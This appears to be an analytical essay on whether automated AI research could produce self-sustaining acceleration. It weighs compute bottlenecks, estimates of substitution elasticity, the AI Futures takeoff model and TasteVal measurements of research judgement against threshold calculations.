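Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' own spending. They assumed that a company keeps its costs as low as it can, so it uses more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of that response shows how well one can replace the other:

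ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + *σ* × ln(*w*/*p*)

Here *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage, *p* is the price of compute and *σ* is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute and there is no ceiling. But this version assumes that a given amount of compute is just as useful for research when the company's models are a thousand times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable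 from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because they measure the price of an experiment differently. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on them, as they would if chips could replace researchers. But training runs grew so fast that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spend a growing share on experiments as the price rises, they probably can't replace them with research labour.

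Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the equation completely changed its result, which should not have happened. Whitfill and Wu also tried a different way of calculating compute prices, which lowered the first estimate to 0.89. They call the results similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. It corresponds to an *r* of about −0.12 and a ceiling of roughly 325, although the margin of error includes 1, where there is no ceiling.

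The data on research compute are the weakest part of the analysis. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

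Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also cite Josh You's 2025 estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, far from the ratio Whitfill and Wu had used. Some newer models don't address whether labour can substitute for compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves experiment-compute bottlenecks to future research.

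### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Forethought accepts that compute could limit progress but thinks the figures from manufacturing exaggerate the problem. Economists usually estimate *r* where the ratio of labour to capital has varied only about twofold, so applying their estimates to a 900-fold increase is a huge extrapolation. The estimates also usually cover short periods and count only additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods *r* seems closer to 0, possibly because firms find new ways of working that suit their inputs. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks, though finding out which way of working is better may take experiments.

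Another reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of ability on the same chips. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* makes the related criticism that the production function describes a single period and omits the effect of past discoveries on later research.

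A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that efficiency gains do not increase their number. Forethought responds that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the world can run fewer such experiments than ten years ago because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured gains to the transformer, whose advantage increased as companies trained larger models. Measured progress could therefore have stayed fast even while researchers made fewer important discoveries.

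Forethought also points out that a company can choose the kinds of research that need the least compute. Better prompts, better software around a model and specialised fine-tuning all need relatively few large experiments. One interviewee said that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of compute does. Another proposed having large teams of AI workers produce high-quality text to train the next model. A shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked every approach of this kind. But nobody knows how much progress these methods would bring without better pretraining.

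For these reasons, Forethought thinks *r* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, though it bases this largely on a list of things that abundant AI labour could do. It also says that the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But under the formula, the pace with 900 times the labour is already three times as high when *r* = 0 as when *r* = −0.2.

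*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* uses a thought experiment instead of estimating *r*. It imagines SlowCorp, which has the same total compute as an ordinary AI company, NormalCorp, but a fiftieth of the time to use it, a fifth of the staff and nobody better than today's median researcher. The essay guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its own time or less. AutomatedCorp's workforce improves on NormalCorp's by a similar amount, with 50 times as many workers, all world-class and 50 times as fast. The essay argues that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should help about as much as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, unless today's researchers happen to be near some limit. Its best guess is a speedup of 20 times.

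If going from slow workers to human ones helps a lot, anyone who expects a low ceiling has to explain why going further would not. But SlowCorp would struggle partly because it had to use methods designed for a different company. One commenter observed that it could not finish a normal pretraining run in its single week. If AI researchers had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions, they would have developed shorter, more parallel training runs and more automatic tuning, and SlowCorp would do much better. The gain from moving to human workers would then be smaller, which would weaken the case for a large gain from going further. Another commenter doubted that a thousand research groups would have a thousand times as many insights, since they might keep finding the same twenty.

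### Waiting for results

Extra labour does not shorten the pretraining run that SlowCorp can't finish. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats training time as a separate obstacle from the fixed number of chips, because training each new generation of models could take months. According to the paper, there are plausible ways around both. More chips shorten a run only as far as a company can divide the work among them. When a researcher needs one result before choosing the next experiment, more chips help only by making that run finish sooner.

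Suppose a project takes 12 weeks, with 8 spent thinking and coding and 4 spent waiting for four week-long runs, each planned using the previous run's result. AI workers who think 30 times as fast would cut the 8 weeks to about 2 days, but the runs would still take 4 weeks, so the project would finish only 2.8 times as fast. More copies of these workers could try alternatives in parallel if there were enough chips, but they could not get the fourth result any sooner.

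Better judgement can also shorten this delay. A researcher who finds the answer in two runs instead of four finishes the same project 5.3 times as fast. Smaller pilots would also help, if their results can be trusted at larger scale. In robotics, feedback also comes from physical tests, which one interviewee expected to be very slow compared with the thinking. The interviewee suggested using abundant labour to build laboratories that produce results faster.

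### Experiments that could measure the limit

Cunningham and colleagues suggest three ways for AI companies to measure how well labour can replace compute. A company could give its teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

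The survey could show which input managers find scarcer now, but it would provide little evidence of whether there is a ceiling. Under the production function above, doubling labour multiplies the pace by 1.38 if *r* is −0.4, 1.40 if it is −0.2 and 1.41 if it is 0, differences too small for any manager to detect. Multiplying labour by 100 multiplies the pace by 3.9, 6.0 and 10 respectively. A company could use AI labour to test for a ceiling, because it can run a hundred times as many agents for a few weeks but can't hire a hundred times as many people.

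If agents repeated one another's ideas, labour would look less useful than it could be, so the test would partly measure how well the company organised the agents. A few weeks might also be too short for a team to change how it works, and Forethought expects such changes to weaken the bottleneck.

The test could also vary compute by randomly assigning GPU budgets to similar teams, then checking which of their discoveries still help in much larger models. The results would show whether many small experiments can replace a few large ones, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. The check would need training runs near the frontier, which only a few companies can afford.

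## Whether better AI judgement can make progress speed itself up

Choosing better experiments speeds up research, as adding chips would, but a single improvement in judgement brings only a one-time gain. The experiments also lead to the next model, and if that model chooses experiments better still, the gain repeats. A laboratory could then keep speeding up without adding chips. But each round could instead take longer than the last, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

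### When each round is faster than the last

Let *S* be software efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory needs half as much training compute to reach the same level of ability. Let *J* be research judgement, measured by how much progress an average experiment brings. With labour and compute held constant, a standard model of innovation gives

growth rate of *S* ∝ *J* / *S*^*β*

where *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 1, each doubling of *S* takes twice as much research effort as the one before. Suppose each doubling of *S* also brings *m* doublings of judgement. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(*m* − *β*), so progress accelerates if *m* is greater than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. The table assumes that *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

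| Doublings of judgement per doubling of efficiency (*m*) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the last row, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. Real progress would reach some limit first, but even four doublings in 31 months would be a large change.

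Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They point out that automating all of AI research would not guarantee it, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. In the first row of the table, AI could do all the research and progress would still slow down. Ideas have become harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort.

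Anthropic's doubled pace in 2026 is not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration either, because the company's training compute was still growing.

### Judgement in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model in which judgement largely determines how fast AI improves after it has automated coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides AI progress into three stages. AI first takes over all of a company's coding, then matches the judgement of the best human researcher, and finally improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

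The model calculates research effort as

research effort = judgement × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, which can only partly replace each other, so faster coding soon stops helping. Judgement multiplies the whole result and has no such bottleneck. The group therefore expects better judgement to be the main cause of any very fast takeoff. In the extreme case, which it calls a "taste-only singularity", improvements in judgement alone make each doubling of ability faster than the last.

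In the model, human researchers' judgement follows a bell curve. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. AI moves up the same scale by a fixed distance each time effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) doubles. AI replaces the researchers it overtakes, so the company's average judgement rises slowly at first and faster later.

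The scale also continues beyond the human range. An AI three times as far above the median as the 99.9th-percentile researcher would get about 50 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher (3.7³), before allowing for the model's upper limits on judgement. No researcher that good has ever existed, so nobody can check whether the scale holds at that level.

The results are sensitive to the rate at which judgement improves because that rate is an exponent. Suppose *β* is 0.8. If *m* is 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes 7% longer than the last, and if *m* is 0.9, each takes 7% less time. After ten doublings, the next one takes twice as long as the first if *m* is 0.7 and half as long if it is 0.9. In some simulations, AI therefore goes from matching the best human judgement to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more compute.

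The group says only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, trusts its forecasts of takeoff speed less than its forecasts of when AI will automate coding.

### Replacing a guess with TasteVal's measurement

On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled for every 4.6-point gain in ECI since GPT-5.2, while Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply that judgement doubles about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn used 10,000 simulations to test what would happen if the model used the rate they measured.

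| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of judgement | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with self-sustaining acceleration from judgement alone | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Changing this one rate brings the median forward by more than a year and a half. By comparison, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which combined new evidence with improvements to the model, shortened its timelines only slightly.

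Jaffe and Sherburn call their result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It needs four assumptions:

- The rate since GPT-5.2 continues throughout the forecast.
- For each ECI point, judgement improves as fast in frontier research as it does on TasteVal's single-GPU tasks.
- The parts of judgement that TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters are right.

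The first assumption extrapolates from a trend of about three doublings over several years. The 95% interval for the rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original value of about 8. Part of the recent rise may come from how the compute multiplier works, since final scores on TasteVal have not accelerated.

The second and third assumptions are harder to check, because TasteVal tests neither large training runs nor the choice of problems. Jaffe and Sherburn say their forecasts are upper bounds if the unmeasured abilities improve more slowly.

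### An estimate for the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach, estimating the combined effect of all the ways AI helps research. In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage growth in software efficiency for each 1% growth in research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1, which corresponds to a *β* of 1. The last term is about 6.5, because a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software raises the score as much as more compute does. The gain in research effort per ECI point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154.

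Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by about 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, they took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. They assumed that AI gave no uplift in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and that the fourfold uplift came with a 16-point rise in ECI. That gives ln(4)/16, or about 0.09 per point, well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required an uplift of about twelvefold.

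The true figure is probably lower still. Greenblatt's uplift estimate of 1.55, for example, would give only about 0.03. People are also just one input to research, so making them more productive raises total research effort by less. But 0.09 is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think recent gains in ability have helped research more than earlier ones, so the current figure could be higher.

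The threshold is uncertain too. Suppose research inputs still triple each year but efficiency grows at one of the other rates in the literature.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small-scale training) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5 times (frontier-scale training) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3 times (the main calibration) | 1.00 | 0.154 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's guess for all improvements) | 2.10 | 0.07 |

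With tenfold growth, the estimate of 0.09 would already exceed the threshold. But research inputs have probably also been growing faster. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs lowers the return to research and raises the threshold again.

Scale-dependent methods are a further problem because the condition holds training compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only while training runs are large enough to use them, so ability eventually stops rising without more compute. They also suggest, more hopefully, that there may be so many scale-dependent methods because growing compute led researchers to look for them. With fixed compute, automated researchers might look for other kinds of improvement.

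Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining, it might not stay that way. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate at first, but even if the improved process needed no compute, the total compute required would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts. They are especially likely if AI's judgement improves mainly on work that is easy to check.

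### Adding judgement to the economic model

In the economic model, a more capable AI helps by making each unit of compute spent on running AI workers more productive. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second benefit: better judgement makes each unit of experiment compute more productive. A doubling every 4.6 ECI points is a gain of ln(2)/4.6, or 0.151 per point. The total gain in research effort per point is then

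*γ* × (share of spending on AI workers) + 0.151 × (share of spending on experiments)

where *γ* is the gain in AI workers' productivity per ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues put *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3, based on older estimates of how far a more capable model can replace a larger number of attempts.

The table shows how large *γ* must be to reach the threshold of 0.154 for several ways of dividing a research budget.

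| People | Experiments | AI workers | *γ* needed without better judgement | *γ* needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 33% | 20% | 47% | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 33% | 40% | 27% | 0.58 | 0.35 |

When AI has replaced all human researchers, better judgement makes a large difference. If experiments take half the budget, better judgement lowers the required *γ* from just above the estimated range to near the bottom of it. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, a *γ* of about 0.21 is enough for almost any division of the budget between experiments and AI workers.

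The result weakens if a third of the budget still goes to people, because in this formula a better AI doesn't improve that third. The other two-thirds must then improve by an average of 0.154/(2/3), or 0.23 per point, but better judgement improves the part spent on experiments by only 0.151 per point. AI workers have to make up the shortfall, so *γ* must be in the upper half of its range. Once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget, no value of *γ* in that range is enough.

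A third is realistic, since a 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a laboratory still spends that much on people and a large part of the rest on experiments, the loop would not sustain itself, even with TasteVal's rate. Replacing the remaining people could therefore matter far more than their share of the work suggests, but it would require AI to do everything they do, including choosing problems.

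The calculation also assumes that *γ* does not already include better judgement. If AI workers become more productive partly because they choose better experiments, the formula counts the same gain twice.

TasteVal's rate of 0.151 is just below the threshold of 0.154, so even if better judgement raised the productivity of all research spending, it would not quite be enough on its own to make progress speed itself up. However, the 95% interval, from 0.08 to 0.22, includes values on both sides of the threshold. The same measurement gives a much more optimistic result in the AI Futures Model, presumably because ideas usually get harder to find more slowly under Kokotajlo's parameters than in the economic model. A more precise estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find would therefore help as much as measuring judgement.

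### Judgement learned from experiments

Both models assume that judgement improves with an AI's general ability. Oliver Sourbut argues in *You can't skip exploration* that researchers acquire judgement mainly by seeing how experiments turn out, and that it loses value as a field moves on. Sourbut expects it to lose value quickly in a fast-moving field such as AI, where intuitions about one kind of model may be wrong for the next. Better reasoning helps a researcher choose experiments but cannot replace the knowledge gained from running them.

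A simple formula illustrates the argument:

yearly change in *J* = *e* × *X* − *δ* × *J*

Here *X* is the number of experiments a laboratory learns from each year, *e* is how much judgement it gains from each, and *δ* is the rate at which judgement goes out of date. Judgement stops growing when it reaches *eX*/*δ*. If a laboratory gains 100 units of judgement a year and loses 50% of its stock each year, its judgement levels off at 200 units. If research then moves twice as fast and the loss rises to 100% while the yearly gain stays the same, judgement falls to 100 units, so faster progress would partly undo the improvement in judgement that produced it.

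If this is right, a fixed supply of compute limits judgement as well as the number of experiments, because it limits *X*. Judgement could then improve without more compute only if AI learned more from each experiment or what it learned stayed useful for longer.

TasteVal's rapid trend does not refute this, because training compute and experiment compute were both growing throughout the period it covers. The trend therefore can't show how judgement would improve if that growth stopped. In practice, a laboratory's compute may keep growing, since better models bring in revenue that can pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can also sustain an acceleration, but they expect it to work more slowly, and shortages of power or capital could interrupt it.

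### Learning more from each experiment

Sourbut acknowledges that AI has ways to raise *e* that people lack. Copies of a model can share everything they observe, and together they can see far more experiments than any person could in a career. They can also spend much longer considering what each result means.

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a method in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online exchange about whether judgement could improve itself in this way. A company could train a model to predict the results of tens of thousands of past experiments, small and large. The model could then skip experiments whose results it could already predict and run those likely to be most informative. Training a person on so many examples would be very hard, but AI can learn from them easily because each has a clear outcome.

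The exchange also gives a reason to expect that judgement can become much better than human judgement. The best researchers may learn about ten times as much from each experiment as those at the 90th percentile, although their brains and experience are very similar. If such small differences matter so much, human judgement is probably far from any natural limit. But this is little evidence of how many experiments an AI would need to acquire much better judgement.

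Greenblatt started from the assumption that doubling the efficiency of AI software would double the research labour AI can supply. Allowing for better judgement, Greenblatt thought the increase might be closer to 2.5 times (2^1.3), but had no strong view.

This is a good answer to the claim that judgement can't outgrow compute, because a model could learn far more from the same experiments. It is less convincing as an argument for lasting acceleration, because once a model has learned what it can from a company's records, further gains depend on new experiments. The records also contain far fewer large training runs than small ones, so the model would have the least evidence about the choices that use the most compute.

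A company could measure how quickly judgement goes out of date by training a model on experiments up to some date and testing it on later ones. Tong and colleagues' citation predictor gives a rough indication, since its training helped almost as much on papers published after the training data ended as on earlier ones. But knowledge about which training methods work may go out of date much faster than knowledge about which papers become popular.
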